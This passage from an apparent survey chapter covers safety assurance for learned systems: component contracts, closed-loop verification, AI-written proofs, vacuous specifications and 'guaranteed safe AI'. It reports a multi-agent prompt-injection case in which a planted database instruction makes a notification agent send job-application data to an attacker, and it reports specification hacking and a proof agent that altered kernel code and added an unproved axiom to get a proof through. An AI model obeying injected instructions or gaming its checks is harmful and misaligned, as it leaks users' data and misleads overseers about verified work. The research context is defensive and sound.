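Each component's guarantee depends on what the others do. Engineers can make these dependencies explicit by writing a contract for each component, which states what it may assume about its inputs and what it then guarantees about its outputs. For the emergency braking calculation at 70 km/h, two contracts might look like this:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
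|---|---|---|
| Perception network | Daylight and a clean camera | It reports every pedestrian at 40 metres or more |
| Braking controller | It learns of every pedestrian at 38 metres or more, and the brakes can slow the car by 8 metres per second every second | The car stops at least 5 metres short |

The contracts fit together because 40 metres is more than 38. The car therefore stops in time, but only in daylight, with a clean camera and good grip, and neither contract guarantees those conditions.

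Engineers cannot guarantee that a real network will report every pedestrian. Suppose the network reports the pedestrian in 99.9% of encounters, and the brakes work as promised in 99.99%. The chance that at least one fails is at most 0.1% + 0.01% = 0.11%, whether or not the failures are independent. This bound holds only for encounters like those on which engineers measured the 99.9%. Zheng and colleagues say this condition must stay attached to the network's guarantee when engineers combine it with others.

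Peters-Gill and colleagues found mismatched contracts in a system of three CaMeL agents. A user asked an orchestrator agent to send a summary of some job applications to Julie on Slack. The orchestrator got the applications from a database agent, summarised them, and passed the summary to a notification agent to send. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to send the data to an outside email address. The first two agents ignored this instruction, as CaMeL guarantees. But the orchestrator pasted the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as a request from a trusted user. That agent's privileged model then wrote a program that sent the data to both Julie and the attacker.

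Every agent's guarantee held, but the notification agent's guarantee depended on its instructions being trustworthy, and nothing ensured that they were. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data separately, much as a parameterised query does, and by having the interpreter reject any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In their tests, 12.9% of attacks succeeded on average without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with the new protocol. The protocol reduced the share of completed tasks by a further 3.2 percentage points.

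### Closed-loop verification

Engineers can sometimes verify a neural network together with the system it controls, such as a vehicle. A tool starts from a set of possible states and computes every output the network could give, then every state the vehicle could reach before the network acts again. It repeats this for each step. This is called closed-loop verification because each output of the network affects its next input.

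An annual competition, ARCH, measures how well such tools work. In 2026, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, 2026). The networks had at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers, tiny compared with the largest networks that verifiers can handle in isolation. Across the 23 separate problems in their combined results, the tools proved the required property in 14, found a violation in 7 and left 2 unresolved. These outcomes were essentially the same as in 2025, although one tool, JuliaReach, became several times faster on some problems.

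The table compares three of the tools. The fourth, immrax, reported results on only six problems and changed how the networks acted.

| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps a safe distance for 5 seconds | Proved in 3 s | Proved in 3 s | Proved in 0.5 s |
| Drone with four rotors reaches a set height and stays there | Proved in 33 s | Proved in 58 min | Unresolved |
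| Robot avoids an obstacle, ordinary training | Proved in 412 s | Proved in 135 s | Unresolved |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, training for robustness | Proved in 2 s | Proved in 22 s | Proved in 8 s |
| Cart balances a pole | Proved for a smaller set of starting states | Unresolved | No result |
| Spacecraft keeps to a speed limit while docking | Unresolved | No result | Unresolved |

These small networks are hard to verify partly because they run repeatedly. Every computed set is slightly too large, and the excess carries over into the next step. If each step made the set 2% wider, it would be 2.7 times too wide after the 50 steps of the car problem, but about 20,000 times too wide after the 500 steps of the pole problem. CORA could prove the pole problem only after reducing each of the four starting ranges to 40% of its width, leaving less than 3% of the original starting states. The robot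 results show that training can help as much as better tools.

Closed-loop results also depend on details that a proof about the network alone would not cover. In one problem, small networks generate advice for a pilot on whether to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. An aircraft that starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second stays safe if the pilot follows the advice with a moderate acceleration, but not if the pilot makes the worst choice the advice allows. In another problem, a network that moves a pendulum passed when it acted 20 times a second, but failed when analyzed with the tool immrax, which assumes that the network acts continuously.

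A more serious limit of these proofs for driving is that the network in the car problem receives the exact distance to the car ahead. The proof therefore shows that the car is safe if its perception is perfect, so engineers still need separate evidence about the perception network.

### The Foundation Model Assurance Stack

In October 2026 Zheng and colleagues proposed a framework for combining these methods in vehicles and robots that use large pretrained models, such as language models. They call it the Foundation Model Assurance Stack. It has three "pillars" and a layer that works while the system runs:

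- **Construction.** The large models do not control the vehicle directly. They help to build a structured description of the surroundings, for example a list of objects with their positions and movements, which conventional software can use.
- **Testing.** Engineers test whether the whole system follows rules written in terms of those objects. Large models can help to turn traffic laws and accident reports into test scenarios, but other software checks the results.
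- **Verification.** Engineers verify contracts, the connections between components, and each translation from one form of information to another. They also derive monitors and safety limits from the properties they have proved.
- **Operation.** A Simplex architecture uses those monitors and limits to decide when a verified fallback should take over.

The structured description lets engineers state requirements about objects instead of pixels, as in the 5-metre rule. Zheng and colleagues also want each perception report to include its uncertainty, how long it remains valid and the conditions under which it is reliable. A component that can't identify something should report "unknown" rather than guess, so that the rest of the system can slow down.

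But the description is only as good as the perception that produces it. A list can have the right format and pass every formal check and still omit a pedestrian. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this, saying the description should not count as unquestionable truth. They present the stack as a research agenda. Its main contribution is to show which evidence each part of a safety argument needs, and evidence about perception is still required.

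### What to check after retraining

Developers often retrain a network to improve it, but a network that is better on average can still break a contract. Suppose the new version of the perception network misses fewer pedestrians overall, but sometimes reports a person in dark clothes at only 36 metres. The proof about the braking controller is still valid, but its assumption that the network reports pedestrians by 38 metres is now false. The car might stop only about 3 metres from that person instead of 5.

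Retraining can affect other parts of the system in less obvious ways. If a planning network learned from the old perception network's outputs, the new outputs differ from its training data, which is a distribution shift. A monitor may also stop working if it switches when the perception network's confidence falls below 0.7. The old network's confidence may have dropped below that threshold when it was likely to be wrong, but if the new network's confidence stays high even when it is wrong, the monitor will not switch in time. If developers retrain two perception systems on the same new images, the systems may start to fail together more often, even though each has improved.

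Zheng and colleagues argue that engineers need not verify the whole system again if the new component satisfies the same contract, its outputs keep the same meaning, and the translations that use them still preserve the information that matters. In the braking example, this would mean checking:

- whether the network still reports pedestrians at 40 metres, under all the conditions in its contract
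- whether distances, coordinates, confidence scores and "unknown" still mean the same thing
- whether the monitor's thresholds still separate safe situations from dangerous ones
- how often the network now fails together with any second channel
- how the whole car behaves in closed-loop tests, especially near the limits at which the fallback takes over

If the new network cannot meet the old contract, the engineers have to write a weaker one and recheck every component that relied on the old guarantee. With a guarantee of 36 metres, for example, they could lower the car's top speed.

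The first check requires a lot of data when engineers can assess a network only by testing it. If the limit is one missed pedestrian in 1,000, the rule of three requires about 3,000 new encounters for every update, or 156,000 a year with weekly updates. Reusing the same encounters would take less work, but if developers keep choosing the version that does best on them, the results gradually become less informative about new encounters.

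The proof for a Simplex fallback still holds after the learned controller is retrained, because it does not depend on that controller. As long as the vehicle, the monitor and the monitor's sensors stay the same, engineers can replace the network every week without repeating the proof. They still have to check how often the fallback takes over, since a car that brakes hard every few minutes may satisfy its safety proof but be useless.

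## What is left to assure when AI writes the proofs?

The safety proof for a Simplex fallback holds whatever the learned controller does. Engineers can get the same independence from an AI that writes software. The AI writes a program and a proof that the program meets its specification, and a small conventional proof checker accepts or rejects the proof. A proof that passes is valid even if the AI is unreliable or contains a backdoor, so engineers can assure the program without assuring the AI.

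This works because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Factorising 8,051 by hand takes some searching, but anyone can confirm the answer, 83 × 97, with one multiplication, no matter who found it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude, working largely on its own for 11 days, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, with 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines in the language Lean. Someone who trusts Lean's checker can accept the proof without reading those lines, after confirming only that it adds no assumptions of its own and that its final statement is Fermat's: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> = c<sup>n</sup> when n is greater than 2.

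That statement fits on one line, but the final statement about a piece of software can run to thousands of lines, and people have to decide whether it is the right one.

### The xv6 proof

The largest published example of AI-written proofs for an operating system is in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, by Frans Kaashoek and Nickolai Zeldovich of MIT (last revised October 2026). They verified xv6, a small Unix-like teaching system whose kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly. Claude agents wrote about 1.27 million lines of proof for the Rocq proof checker, and tools generated another 330,000. The work took 102 days from the initial idea.

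The main theorem concerns what appears on the screen. If the user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages. If the user saves a word to a file and then switches the power off and on, the file must still contain that word. For the theorem to hold, the kernel has to run programs correctly on eight processor cores, handle interrupts at any moment and recover the file system no matter when the power is cut. The theorem is about the bytes of the compiled kernel, so nobody has to trust the compiler. If the user overwrites the program that reads commands, the theorem no longer limits what appears on the screen, but the kernel's own data stay intact.

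Agents also wrote a specification for every function in the kernel, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not need to check these closely. If one function's specification is too weak, the proof of another function that relies on it fails, and Rocq rejects the main theorem. A sceptical reader therefore has to examine only the main theorem and the definitions behind it. These come to about 4,600 lines, plus a 21,000-line model of the RISC-V processor that the organisation behind the RISC-V standard has adopted.

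The theorem limits what the system may print but does not require it to print anything, so a kernel that froze at start-up would satisfy it. Running xv6 shows that it does not freeze, but no proof guarantees that every program keeps making progress. The theorem also does not rule out one program learning another's secrets, and it assumes that each core's writes become visible to the other cores in a stricter order than the RISC-V standard requires.

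### What the people did

Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed at least 6,058 prompts, or about 60 a day between them. Half had 13 words or fewer, such as "finish the consoleintr proof". They used the long ones mostly to settle design questions, because the agents were good at proofs but poor at choosing abstractions. For the file system, the agents at first wrote specifications about individual bytes on the disk, which became too long and fragile to work with. The researchers made them define files and directories first, and then the agents could finish the proofs.

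Several times an agent spent days adding lemmas without getting closer to its goal. Each time, the researchers threw the work away and started again with a more precise goal. Three parts of the project needed three attempts. The researchers think these failures all happened because they had not fully understood the problem they were setting.

While verifying the function that allocates a new file in the xv6 kernel, one agent ran into a bug that it did not recognise. It changed the kernel's code and added an axiom, a statement that Rocq accepts without proof. Rocq can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, so an automatic check can find the added axiom.

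The other failure passed every automatic check. Agents had proved that the file system survives a power cut, but their theorem assumed that the computer starts each time with a fresh copy of the original disk. The proof was valid but did not cover what happens to a user's files. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document, which the researchers had not read in full. They found out only when they asked whether every part of the project was finished.

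The verification exposed ten bugs in the kernel and one in grep, a program that searches text. One bug let a core run leftover instructions from an earlier program after loading a new one. This can happen on some real processors, but not on the emulator the developers had used to test xv6.

The description of the processor also had two bugs, one in the model itself and one in the tool that translates it into Lean. The researchers found the first because it made a property of the kernel impossible to prove. An error that makes the model simpler than the hardware is more dangerous, because it makes proofs easier. The researchers' first model of the disk carried out requests in order, whereas the emulator's disk can reorder them. No failed proof would have revealed this. They found it by running 77 small test programs and comparing the results with the model, which revealed 35 discrepancies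 in all. Even a project with 1.6 million lines of proof needed ordinary testing to check what its proofs assumed about the hardware.

### A comparison with seL4

The original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's proof took 102 days, or about seven person-months if both worked full time. They spent less than $3,000 on Claude subscriptions, plus the cost of rented computers. The two kernels are similar in size, but the proofs differ in scope.

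| | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Designed with verification in mind | Yes | No |
| Processor cores | One | Eight |
| Devices that write to memory directly | Assumed to behave correctly | Modelled, with a verified disk driver |
| File system inside the kernel | No | Yes |
| Every call to the kernel returns | Proved | Not proved |
| Secrets do not leak between programs | Proved later, except through timing | Not proved |

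The xv6 proof covers more of the hardware and more kinds of service, while the seL4 proofs cover properties that matter more for security. AI was also not the only reason the xv6 proof took less time. The MIT researchers are experts in this kind of proof, and they could build on an existing logic for concurrent programs and an existing model of the processor.

AI may make the greatest difference to maintenance. One small optimisation of seL4 took about a person-year of new proof work. The MIT team updated its proof 26 times for new versions of xv6. The median update took 35 minutes of an agent's time and two prompts, and the slowest took about 12 hours. Most of these updates were easier than the seL4 one because the main change was to addresses in the compiled kernel. But each one broke many proofs, and the researchers doubt that human proof engineers would have been willing to repair them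 after every recompilation.

### Bugs beside the proof

Ten AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib. One of its main theorems states that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 attempt to break lean-zip. The author removed the theorems and documentation before giving the code to a Claude agent, so that the agent would not find out the code was verified and give up. The agent set up 16 fuzzers, programs that run software on huge numbers of altered inputs to make it fail.

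In 105 million runs over about 19 hours, the fuzzers found no memory errors in the verified code. That is impressive because such errors have been common in this kind of software for decades. The fuzzers found two bugs outside the verified code, and a 156-byte ZIP file with a false size in its header was enough to trigger each one.

One bug was in lean-zip's ZIP archive reader, which nobody had verified. The reader took the size from the file's header and tried to reserve that much memory, so a header that gave a size of several exabytes crashed the program. The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To reserve n bytes, the runtime adds 24 for its own records. If n is 2<sup>64</sup> − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps round to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes, and the program may copy far more data into that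 space than fits.

A further proof could close the first gap. The second is harder to close, because the runtime is part of the trusted computing base of every such program, and the bug affected every version of Lean 4 released until then. The theorem about compression is still true of the functions as Lean defines them, but the machine relies on the runtime to execute them. A theorem about compiled bytes, like the one for xv6, would have had to cover the runtime as well.

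### Proofs of very little

With lean-zip, people could at least see which parts had theorems. A single figure for how many programs were "verified" may not show whether there was anything to prove. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny programmer writes what a piece of code guarantees in an "ensures" clause, and the verifier tries to prove it. Without such a clause, the verifier still checks other things, such as whether the program eventually stops, but there is no claim about the result for it to check.

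One of their examples is a program that should return the largest number in a list. Suppose that a separate specification file defines a condition called MaxCorrect, which holds only if the result is in the list and nothing in the list is larger. They distinguish three levels:

1. The verifier accepts the program. A program that always returns 0 and has no ensures clause can get this far.
2. The program has at least one ensures clause. The same program reaches this level if it guarantees only that its result is not negative.
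3. An ensures clause refers to something in the specification file, such as MaxCorrect. A program that always returns 0 now fails.

Vempaty and colleagues ran an earlier method for generating verified Python programs, using Claude Opus 4.7, on three sets of short programming tasks.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, share of all programs | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
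| Level 2, share of accepted programs | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Level 3, share of accepted programs | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The likely reason is that the example in the method's prompt has a list of tests instead of an ensures clause, and Dafny assumes during verification that these tests pass. Most of the generated programs were right, since 92.6% of the HumanEval ones passed that benchmark's basic tests. Passing verification added little to the evidence from those basic tests.

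Level 3 checks wording, so the 1.9% is not the share of proofs that are meaningful, as the paper warns. A program that doubles x and guarantees that its result equals 2 × x has a complete specification, yet it fails Level 3 because its ensures clause names nothing in the specification file. A clause that names a condition from that file would pass even if the condition were always true. The more telling figure is that 94.7% of accepted HumanEval programs have no ensures clause, so nothing is proved about their results.

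Reaching Level 3 is not enough either. If MaxCorrect required only that the result is not negative, a program that returned 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 would pass. Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that rejects any component below Level 3. On two sets of Rust tasks, 11% and 15% of its fully verified programs still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are one possible cause, but errors in the tests or in the translation from Dafny to Rust could also contribute. A more direct way to find weak specifications is to check whether they reject answers known to be wrong. The weak version of MaxCorrect would fail this check because it accepts 0 for 5, 3, 7.

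Weak specifications do more harm when developers train an AI to satisfy them. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained open-source models by rewarding them for Dafny programs that the verifier accepted. The reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but some of the gain came from what Tan calls specification hacking, in which a model exploits a loose specification instead of solving the task. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let the models retry using the verifier's messages, the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. A model rewarded for getting proofs accepted would also be rewarded for exploiting bugs in the proof checker.

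The AI must therefore not be able to change what it has to prove. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares each proposed program with the original file and rejects it if any original requirement is missing. The system also rejects commands that tell Dafny to assume something without proof. A second language model then looks for subtler cheating, such as rewriting a condition so that it is always true. The first two checks are ordinary software, but the third is as fallible as any other language model judgement.

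Even a sound specification covers only what it mentions. Breen and colleagues translated their verified programs into Python and ran them on the original competition tests for the tasks. Of the 127 verified programs for easy and medium tasks, 38 passed. The other 89 ran out of time or memory, and none gave a wrong answer. The specifications required correct results but set no limit on time or memory, and the agents had no reason to write efficient code. (The translation into Python also slowed the programs down.)

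### Every legal way to use a library

A specification can also assume too narrow an environment. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. The project used existing fuzz harnesses, short programs that pass a fuzzer's inputs to a library, so nobody had to write specifications. It turned each harness into the theorem that, for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the program finishes normally with no memory errors. Claude then proved the theorem or, if it found a bug, fixed the library. It found hundreds of bugs.

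Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, object that a fuzz harness typically uses the library in only one way. In an example they constructed, a library reads data in pieces. It should check each request against the number of bytes remaining, but mistakenly checks it against the total size. The harness opens the data, reads once and closes it. The two numbers are equal on the first read, so the proof succeeds for every input. But a program that makes two 40-byte reads from a 64-byte source gets 16 bytes from beyond the end, which could be another user's data.

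In Wing's notation, E, M ⊨ P, the library is M and the programs that call it are part of E. The proof is valid for an E that contains a single well-behaved program. Lim and colleagues propose a "verification harness", which treats its input as a list of instructions such as open, read and close, and runs any sequence that the library's rules allow. A proof about this harness would cover every program that follows the rules, leaving out those that break them, for example by reading before opening, because their crashes are not the library's fault.

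AI agents worked out the rules from each library's code and documentation and wrote harnesses for 29 of the libraries. The researchers then reviewed the harnesses. On average, the new harnesses call 89.3% of a library's functions, compared with 22.1% for the old ones. This shows how much of a typical library the first proofs did not cover, though it doesn't measure how many sequences of calls a harness allows, which is the real aim. The researchers left out two libraries with more than 2,000 functions each, because people could not have reviewed such large harnesses properly.

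So far these are only better statements to prove. The old proofs could follow a fixed sequence of calls, but the new ones need a fact that stays true after any number of calls, such as "the reading position never passes the end of the data". Lim and colleagues have published the new harnesses as a challenge for others. The existing proofs are still useful to someone who worries about malicious files and whose program uses a library exactly as the old harness does. But other users may see the word "verified" and assume that the proofs cover their programs too.

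### What the user meant

The rules for a library are at least partly written down, but new software usually starts with a request in ordinary language. Burns, Elbaum and colleagues (2026) use the term "intent gap" for the difference between what people want and what the software does. Their August report, *Beyond Code*, came from a workshop held by the Computing Community Consortium, a US research body. As AI takes over the coding, they expect engineers' main question to change from "Did we build the system right?" to "Did we build the right system?"

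Suppose a shop asks for a program that gives 10% off orders over £50. The request doesn't settle whether the £50 includes delivery, or whether a customer who returns half the order keeps the discount. An AI that writes both the specification and the code will probably make the same choices in both. The proof will then succeed even if those choices are wrong, and the shop may not find out for months.

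Burns and colleagues recommend research on models that ask users about such points instead of silently choosing. They also want tools to record how each request became a specification and why, so that later engineers can tell which choices were deliberate. Specifications should cover speed, security and availability as well as correct results, which would address the slow programs in the Dafny experiment. The report also proposes comparing specifications, code and tests to find disagreements. This helps less if one model wrote all three, since all three may contain the same misunderstanding. The report notes that AI agents already produce large test suites that wrong behaviour passes. The shop's owner has to settle at least some of these questions, and will probably find a few concrete cases, such as a £48 order with £4 delivery, easier to judge than a formula.

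### Which outputs a program can check

A program can check an AI's output if someone has stated what counts as correct and the program has all the information it needs to decide. Mathematical proofs meet both conditions, and so does conventional software with a good specification. A learned database index comes close, since the database can confirm that it has found the right key. Other outputs are partly checkable. If an AI plans a week of deliveries, a simple program can confirm that no driver has to be in two places at once, but it usually can't confirm that there is no cheaper plan.

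Developers can sometimes turn an uncheckable task into a checkable one. To decide which process runs next, for example, they can ask an AI to write the scheduling policy as ordinary code, as the agents in Polymorph do for Linux, instead of training a network to make the decisions. They could then try to prove that no process waits forever, but they would still have to measure whether the policy is fast.

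The output of a perception system cannot be checked the way a proof can. A report that there is a pedestrian ahead can include a position, which another sensor can examine. A report that the road is clear gives no such position to examine, and it is more dangerous if wrong. Checking it would require a second system that can recognise pedestrians, which would have the same problems as the first.

Advice is difficult for a different reason. Suppose an assistant tells someone with a headache to take a painkiller and wait a week before seeing a doctor. A program can check the dose against a table, but it can't check whether waiting is right, because that depends on facts about the patient that neither the assistant nor the program has, and on how much risk the patient would accept. For outputs like these, assurance still has to come from evidence about the AI itself and from limits on the harm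 it can do.

Many systems combine both kinds of task. An AI could now write a car's braking software and a proof that the car stops in time, and engineers would not need to trust the AI. But the theorem would still assume that a perception network reports every pedestrian from at least 38 metres away.

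## Can an AI system's effects on the world be given a guarantee?

People judge an AI system by its effects, such as whether a car hits someone, and these depend on the world as well as on the software. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending formal proof to such effects. Wing and Seshia are among the paper's 17 authors. An AI system is "guaranteed safe" in their sense if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts:

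- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world.
- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** shows that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

The world model serves the same purpose as the environment model in a classical proof, but it has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification.

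Suppose an AI schedules ten power stations, one hour at a time, with enough in reserve to cover the loss of any one. A blackout then requires at least two failures in the same hour. The specification limits the chance of a blackout to one in a million per hour. In the world model, stations fail independently, each with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000 per hour. There are 45 pairs of stations, so the chance that at least two fail is at most

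45 × (1/10,000)² = 4.5 × 10<sup>−7</sup>

and the verifier accepts the schedule. It would reject a cheaper schedule with no reserve, because the bound would rise to about 1 in 1,000. As with AI-written proofs, nobody has to trust the AI itself.

The "at most" matters because engineers may know only a range that contains a station's failure rate, and they may have no basis for saying which values in the range are likelier. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. Dalrymple and colleagues let the world model return a set of probability distributions, and the verifier can use the worst one.

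### Bounding a risk over time

Most systems change over time, so a verifier can't just count pairs. One method uses reasoning similar to that which limits a gambler's chance of getting rich. A gambler who starts with £1, plays only fair games and never borrows has at most a one in a million chance of ever reaching £1 million. If the chance were higher, the gambler's average wealth would exceed £1, which is impossible in fair games.

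Engineers apply this to a controller by looking for a risk score that is never negative, is at least 1 in every dangerous state, and never rises on average from one step to the next. If the system starts with a score of 10<sup>−6</sup>, its chance of ever reaching a dangerous state is at most 10<sup>−6</sup>. Mathematicians call such a score a supermartingale, and ARIA's *Funded projects* lists work on supermartingales at the University of Birmingham. Developers can train a neural network to produce the score, and a verifier then checks the three conditions. But the verifier has to check them for every state in the world model, so it runs into the same difficulties as verifying other networks.

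### Levels for each part

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the three parts can be more or less rigorous, and grade each by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The scales run from 0 to 5 for the world model, 0 to 7 for the specification and 0 to 10 for the verifier. The table gives some of the levels.

| Part | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited | 4: models with a proof that they simplify the laws of physics soundly |
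| Specification | 2: ordinary language, which another AI interprets | 3: handwritten formal rules for a few properties | 7: everything that humans might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 9: a sound upper bound on the chance of failure |

Having no world model ranks highest among the world-model levels, because the specification then has to hold in every possible world. The seL4 proof treats user programs this way. For specifications, the documents that companies publish about their assistants' behaviour are at level 2, and "the car stays 5 metres from any obstacle" is at level 3. Level 4 ranks above level 3 because it can express more, allowing formal rules in which a neural network is used to interpret words such as "pedestrian".

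For a strong guarantee, the paper requires a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 10, people can also read the proof themselves, which the paper treats as unnecessary when a small program can check it. One system can mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it. Where the proof relies on the looser model, the guarantee is only as good as that model.

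### When the world model is wrong

Suppose the verifier proves that the chance of harm is at most 10<sup>−6</sup> if the world model is right, and there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters. Nothing is known about the risk in that case, so the bound has to allow for certain harm:

0.99 × 10<sup>−6</sup> + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01

The overall bound is about 1%, ten thousand times the figure in the proof. Better proofs hardly change it.

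| Bound in the proof | Overall bound, if the model has a 1% chance of being wrong | Overall bound, if it has a 0.01% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>−4</sup> | 1.01% | 0.0200% |
| 10<sup>−6</sup> | 1.00% | 0.0101% |
| 10<sup>−9</sup> | 1.00% | 0.0100% |

This is an upper limit rather than an estimate, because a wrong model may not lead to harm. If a wrong model led to harm one time in 1,000, the overall risk would be about 1 in 90,000, but the one-in-1,000 figure would have to come from outside the model.

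In the power station example, the proof's weak point is its assumption that stations fail independently, which can understate the risk. In February 2021, extreme cold stopped many Texas power stations at once. A more conservative model might allow for such an event once in 20 years, or nearly six times in a million hours. The verifier would then reject the schedule, so either the AI would have to keep more in reserve or the engineers would have to accept a weaker limit.

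A figure of 1% seems reasonable. Tests of the hardware models behind the xv6 proof found 35 discrepancies, and a computer is far simpler than a power grid and its customers. By the rule of three, a team would need about three million independent predictions without an error to show that fewer than one in a million is wrong. Even then, predictions made in mild weather would not be evidence of accuracy in a cold snap.

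Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule for how model errors add up. If the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a specification that the verifier has proved for n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>

With hourly steps and ε = 1 in 10,000, this is 99.8% for a day but only 42% for a year. They suggest approving the AI for a limited period and verifying it again before it continues. Daily approval does not reduce the year's risk by itself, because 365 days at 99.8% also come to 42%, but it helps if engineers use each day's observations to correct the model.

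They also recommend monitoring the running system for signs that the model is wrong, and switching to a trustworthy backup if any appear. If this caught 99 in 100 model errors in time, the 1% would fall to 0.01%. That would be a larger improvement than any proof could give, though 0.01% is still a hundred times the proved figure.

An AI that searches for plans can make the problem worse. Suppose it considers a million schedules, of which 100 are both cheap and safe. Another 1,000 are cheap but dangerous, and the world model wrongly rates them as safe. The model has misjudged only one schedule in 1,000, yet 1,000 of the 1,100 cheap schedules it rates as safe are dangerous. Even without malice, a search for cheap schedules finds the model's mistakes because leaving out a necessary reserve saves money.

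### Can anyone model the world well enough?

In a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification for AI safety, Andrew Dickson argued that proofs about the physical world can at best be proofs about rough approximations of it. In biology, for example, Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect theory of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because that also depends on facts about human cells. In *Even superintelligent AI can’t just fix all the security bugs*, Saxe (2026) similarly argues that modern programs belong to systems spread across several organisations, which don't show each other their code, so nobody can model the whole system without dangerous simplifications.

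One reply from proponents is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so that a regulator can dispute them. This is true and a good reason to write the model down, but it does not show that the resulting bound will be low enough to be useful.

Another reply is that an AI can be seriously dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and if it can do that, accurate world models must be possible. This reply seems weaker, because an AI breaking into a bank's computers needs only one route that works and can try again after a failure, while a guarantee has to cover every route. The knowledge that makes the AI effective may also be stored in weights that nobody can interpret, whereas the proposal needs a model that people can audit.

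The most useful reply concerns human behaviour. The authors doubt that anyone can model it both accurately and intelligibly, but the model can instead specify a set of things that people might do, and the verifier can check them all. This suits a firewall, but for a medical assistant it has the same drawback as a driving model that lets other drivers steer freely. If the model allows a patient to respond to any advice by swallowing a whole packet of pills, the verifier can't prove any advice safe, so someone has to assume that patients won't do this.

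### Can anyone define harm?

The paper does offer a definition, based on work by Joseph Halpern, one of its authors, and others. Each outcome gets a value from 0 to 1, and each situation gets a default value, meaning what a person could normally expect. An action causes harm if

1. the outcome is worse than the default, and
2. a different action would have led to a better outcome.

Suppose the assistant tells someone with a headache to wait a week before seeing a doctor. The cause turns out to be a bleed in the brain, and the patient survives with lasting damage, an outcome worth 0.4. If the assistant had recommended seeing a doctor that day, the patient would have recovered fully, an outcome worth 1. If the default is 0.9, the advice caused harm.

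The result depends on the default. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme on this approach, Ammann gives the example of a specification that compares outcomes with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. The patient might have waited a week even without the assistant, in which case the default would be 0.4 and the same advice would count as harmless. Mathematics cannot settle which default is right. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to set such criteria through collective deliberation, and they call their definition only a starting point.

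Developers can use a more easily measured substitute for the real aim, but a capable AI may find cases where the two differ. For example, a laboratory might use an AI to design DNA and forbid any sequence that closely resembles a known pathogen's. The AI could satisfy this rule with a dangerous sequence unlike that of any known pathogen.

The proponents' best answer is to start with tasks that don't need a general definition of harm. They suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in a permitted area. These would be valuable, and their specifications are much easier to write. But a guarantee that a synthesiser cannot make the pathogens on a list doesn't cover pathogens missing from the list. These narrower guarantees are more precise, but they give up much of the original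 aim of bounding harm from AI systems in general.

### Do impossibility theorems rule it out?

Critics sometimes cite Rice's theorem, published in 1953. It states that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

No procedure can judge the safety of every program. Given any program Q that has no access to a dam, we can write a second program that runs Q and then opens the dam's gates. The second program is dangerous exactly when Q eventually finishes. A procedure that could judge the safety of every program could therefore also tell whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

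Rice's theorem does not prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is safe. seL4 and xv6 both have proofs, and their developers could change the code when a proof got stuck. A verifier can also return "unknown". Suppose a program opens a dam's gates only if it finds a counterexample to some unsolved conjecture. The program may be safe, but the dam's operator can refuse to run it and ask for a simpler one. The theorem implies that a sound verifier must reject some safe programs, but it does not determine whether the verifier will reject too many useful ones in practice.

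A newer argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string of bits. A million zeros have low complexity, because a short loop can print them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of close to a million bits, since there is no shorter way to describe them than to list them. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, encodes an AI's input, its output and a safety policy as one string x. P(x) means that the output complies with the policy, and K(x) is the complexity of x. The theorem is that for any fixed, sound formal system whose proofs a computer can list, there is a threshold beyond which the system cannot prove any statement of the form

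P(x) and K(x) > n

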